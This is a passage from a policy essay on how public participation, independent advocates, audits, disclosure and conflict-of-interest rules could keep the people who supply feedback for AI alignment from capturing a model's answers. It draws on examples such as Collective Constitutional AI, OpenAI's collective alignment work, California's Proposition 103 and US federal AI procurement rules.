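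A shorter version keeps no more than four compatible criteria for each prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some submitted criteria called for Islamic context, and others called for no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version includes neither request, but it does include a point about gender equality.

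In a follow-up study, people preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, better than chance but with a lot of individual disagreement. OpenAI offers the rubrics as a tool for research and diagnosis, and stresses that they represent the participants' views, not its own.

### Who has the final say

In all of these exercises, people outside the companies supplied opinions and somebody else decided what to do with them:

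| Exercise | Who set the agenda | Who turned opinions into rules | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collective Constitutional AI** | Participants, after 21 examples from the organizers | Researchers, with the consensus score | Anthropic |
| **PRISM** | Researchers, with open questions | Nobody | Nobody, since it made no rules |
| **Collective alignment** | OpenAI | A researcher and an AI model | OpenAI |
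| **CoVal** | OpenAI | Participants, with AI editing | OpenAI, if it uses them at all |

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that developers have explored democratic control of alignment but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted it. However, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

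A developer could bind itself without giving up all control by announcing in advance which questions a panel will settle, promising to adopt any proposal above a certain level of support, and letting someone outside the product team decide on exceptions for safety. This would give the annotators or panellists the kind of authority Coyne describes. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes, as a starting point for discussion, that national AI models have a constitution that citizens continually revise.

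In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that is independent of both AI developers and national governments. Her subject is how fast AI should advance, but an assembly could also consider whom models should serve. Its independence would make it harder for a developer to control the agenda, but would also let a developer ignore the assembly unless a law gave its decisions some force. Whoever chose the experts who brief its members would also have a good deal of power.

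### A seat for the public's advocate

A panel is temporary, while hired experts supply feedback all year. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a permanent check called tripartism. The law would give a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a company profits by persuading the agency to keep quiet, but the agency's silence wouldn't help the company if a second body knew the same facts and could act on them.

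The company could try to win over the public-interest group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making groups compete for the position, so that another group could replace one that had grown too friendly with the industry.

California has used a version of this in insurance since voters passed Proposition 103 in 1988. Consumer groups can challenge insurers' proposed prices, and insurers must pay the costs of groups that make a substantial contribution. This avoids much of Olson's problem, since an advocate doesn't need to collect money from every policyholder. But most of the money has gone to one organization, Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote the measure. The group credits the system with saving drivers billions of dollars, and insurers blame it for long delays. Both could be right, since an advocate who is paid for taking part has some reason to prolong a dispute, even if the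 public gains overall.

Suppose a tenants' association had such a seat at a company whose model gives advice on housing. The three rights might become:

- **Information:** the association could see the instructions to annotators, the draft rubrics and each group's supply share. It could also see the results of retraining the model without landlords' or lawyers' feedback.
- **A seat:** it would attend the meetings at which the developer approves a rubric or a new version of the model, early enough to change the decision.
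- **Enforcement:** it could demand that the developer repeat a disputed set of judgments with different graders, and complain to a regulator if the developer refused.

Enforcement is the hardest part of Ayres and Braithwaite's model to copy. Their group enforces a statute, but an AI developer may have no legal duty to be even-handed between landlords and tenants. Without such a duty, the association could only hold the developer to its own published rules, perhaps through a contract.

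To protect its secrets, the company could also reasonably ask the association's staff to sign confidentiality agreements. If these covered everything, though, they could not warn tenants about a problem. A model also affects far more groups than could each have a seat. The groups that got seats would probably be those already well organized, so a developer would need to rotate the seats and pay for them.

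### Complaints and evidence from outside

People outside a company can also test its models without having a formal role in its decisions. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, argues for evaluations based on what members of the public report about their own experiences with AI. Decision-makers seldom listen to those people directly, but they respond to evaluations. Such evaluations would help detect a bias that the developer's own graders share and therefore don't notice.

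Dai then asks who "the public" is in such a scheme. One answer she considers is users. In her own research she analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which come from real situations but leave out people affected by someone else's use of a chatbot. Researchers can instead recruit participants and ask them all the same questions, but they then see less of how people use AI in ordinary life, and the pay affects who takes part. A typical academic study offers up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states.

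A third option is to let anyone report a problem. Of the three, only this one would easily include a tenant who has never used the landlord's chatbot. It is also the easiest to flood, since a landlords' association could ask all its members to complain.

US federal agencies have long invited public comment on proposed rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Comments from individuals cited the fewest.

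This counts against the simplest version of Wagner's theory, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence, but it does not refute the theory. Businesses sent more of the comments than any other type of organization, and a comment can be long and technical without citing anything. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the comments influenced officials. They also left out 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals.

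They also found that 38 commenters, 5% of the total, accounted for 55% of the cases in which an organization cited its own work. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. A developer that opened its evaluations to everyone should expect a few active organizations, including some charities, to supply much of the evidence.

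A language model could summarize thousands of reports, but *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research in which such summaries systematically left out minority views and changed with the order of the contributions. Staff should at least read a random sample of the originals. They should also tell people what happened to their reports. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

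### Disclosure, audits and conflicts of interest

All of these outsiders could work more easily if they knew who had supplied the feedback. Without naming anyone, a developer could publish its hiring tests, its instructions to annotators and the share of feedback that each group supplied. Publishing the instructions would give annotators' work some of the openness that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) values in written constitutions.

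Disclosure has already worked in a small way. Critics can discuss the InstructGPT contractors because OpenAI published a survey of them and the instructions it gave them. But the useful details differ by subject, so a company could satisfy a badly written disclosure rule with details that don't matter. If most of the people judging answers about housing were landlords, a report of annotators' ages and nationalities wouldn't reveal it.

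An outside auditor could check the figures and run the retraining experiments on the developer's computers. The main danger is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Normally the factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. In the experiment, some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The same arrangement should help with AI, although auditors would have more room to be lenient because judging whether a model favours lawyers is less clear-cut than measuring smoke.

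Conflict-of-interest rules address the last premise of the capture argument, that suppliers gain. Experts who write rubrics could declare what they earn from the subject and stay out of decisions that affect their income. For example, practising lawyers could write the criteria for whether an answer states the law correctly, while tenants and retired lawyers decide when it should recommend paying for advice. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended a similar limit for panels that write treatment guidelines, with members who have conflicts of interest kept to a minority and barred from chairing.

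A strict ban on practising professionals would lose their knowledge, and they often know the most about recent changes in their field. Rules like these also do nothing about an outlook that a whole profession shares, including its retired members.

### When suppliers bargain

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that the people who supply information to AI companies should negotiate as a group. They mainly mean journalists, researchers and artists, but they also include chatbot users, whose conversations create records. Information is cheap to copy, so its price in a competitive market falls towards zero, and the companies that collect it keep most of its value. An organization that the suppliers trust could withhold information until a company agreed to pay for it, report how it uses the data,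 or limit what it builds.

Competition law is an obstacle because independent producers who agree on terms can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues ask governments to declare such alliances legal. They doubt that ordinary regulation would be an adequate substitute, given the political influence of AI companies. They also doubt that freely available models would be, since these may stay behind the best models and profiting from any model takes capital.

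Collective bargaining could help annotators get better pay and speak openly about their instructions, which would bring some of the benefits of disclosure. But it could easily make feedback capture worse, because the suppliers are the group that the affected public needs protection from. If the lawyers who grade legal answers formed an association, it could bargain over rubrics as well as wages, and tenants who rely on those answers would face an organized profession instead of scattered individuals. It would be safer to let suppliers negotiate pay, secrecy and the use of their data, but leave the criteria for good answers to a body that includes the people those answers affect.

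### What European and American rules require

The EU's rules for general-purpose models barely address this kind of capture. The public summary of training data has no field for information about the people who judge answers. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a form on which developers describe how their data was annotated, but the form is for regulators, not the public. The code also provides for outside evaluators to test the most powerful models for large-scale dangers such as help with weapons. It does not call for tests of whether a model favours its annotators, or require rubric writers to declare their interests.

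In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that told US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts. Sellers would have to give users a way to report problems and provide documents such as a summary of how the model works and an acceptable use policy, but none of these is a breakdown of who supplied the feedback.

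Part of the order works like a disclosure rule, because a seller can show compliance by handing over the model's standing instructions, specifications and evaluations. The neutrality requirement is riskier, because someone has to decide which opinions count as bias. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma, but another administration could choose different examples. If a developer adjusted its model to keep a federal contract and sold the same model to everyone, influence over the answers that the whole public receives would pass from one narrow group to another, the officials who defined neutrality.

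Supporters of government purchasing rules for AI can reply that voters elected the government but not the annotators or the company's staff. This is a fair argument about software civil servants use, but a weaker one about a chatbot people use at home, because a purchasing rule doesn't set what the public may read.

Even people with no political aims would struggle to define neutrality. In the town of landlords and tenants, a neutral model could side with each group in half of the disputes, side with tenants in four-fifths of them because they are four-fifths of the town, or never take sides. The panel in Collective Constitutional AI strongly favoured impartiality, and the model trained on its principles matched the opinions of every political group slightly less well than the comparison model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Most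 people probably want a chatbot to do that during an election, but a tenant who has a week to reply to the landlord needs an answer.

### Small panels and slogans

A random sample of 1,000 people is large enough for a simple question, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, although a common complaint about panels is that so few people cannot speak for a country or the world. The margin is much wider for smaller groups. A minority that makes up 2% of the population would have about 20 members on the panel, and a margin of 22 points. OpenAI's participants outside the United States averaged about 37 per country, which gives a margin of 16 points. Recruiting extra members of the most affected groups would help, as long as the organizers gave each of them less weight in the overall totals.

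Framing is harder to fix by recruiting more participants. OpenAI chose every prompt, so participants could not raise problems it had not thought of. Polis does better because participants write most of the statements. Organizers could also let another body, such as the tenants' association with a seat, choose some of the questions.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists "systems captured by political slogans" among the results of writing values as plain text. A sentence can express a considered value, a passing fashion or a campaign message, and a model can't distinguish them by form. Edelman and colleagues would replace such text with structured descriptions of what people care about and why, though they accept that this work is still mostly theoretical.

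The consensus score filters out slogans that divide people but lets through vague ones that everybody likes. One of the public's principles was that the model should choose the response that "most acts as humanity's helpers". Landlords and tenants could both vote for that and still expect opposite answers about the carpet. Asking people to judge particular cases, as OpenAI did, makes it harder for them to agree on words alone.

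### Competition and expertise

Competition between chatbots is only a partial check on capture, though some people would rely on it alone. If a chatbot favours lawyers, its users can switch to one that doesn't, and the company can see that it is losing customers without a panel's help. But this does little for a tenant whose landlord is the customer, because the tenant can't switch. Developers also hire from some of the same data companies, so similar experts may have written the new chatbot's rubrics.

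Popular opinion should not overrule knowledge on questions of fact. Others worry that public input would allow this, but the experience so far is encouraging. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's principles gave a long explanation of why scientists think it was real, while the one trained on Anthropic's constitution declined to answer. The public had asked for objectivity, and training on its principles did not reduce the model's factual knowledge.

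An institution can also divide a mixed question, such as when to see a doctor, between the two groups. Doctors can estimate how many people with a given symptom have a serious illness, and how many of those would be harmed by waiting a week. A panel of patients can then use those estimates to decide how many unnecessary appointments they would accept to prevent one person from being harmed by waiting.
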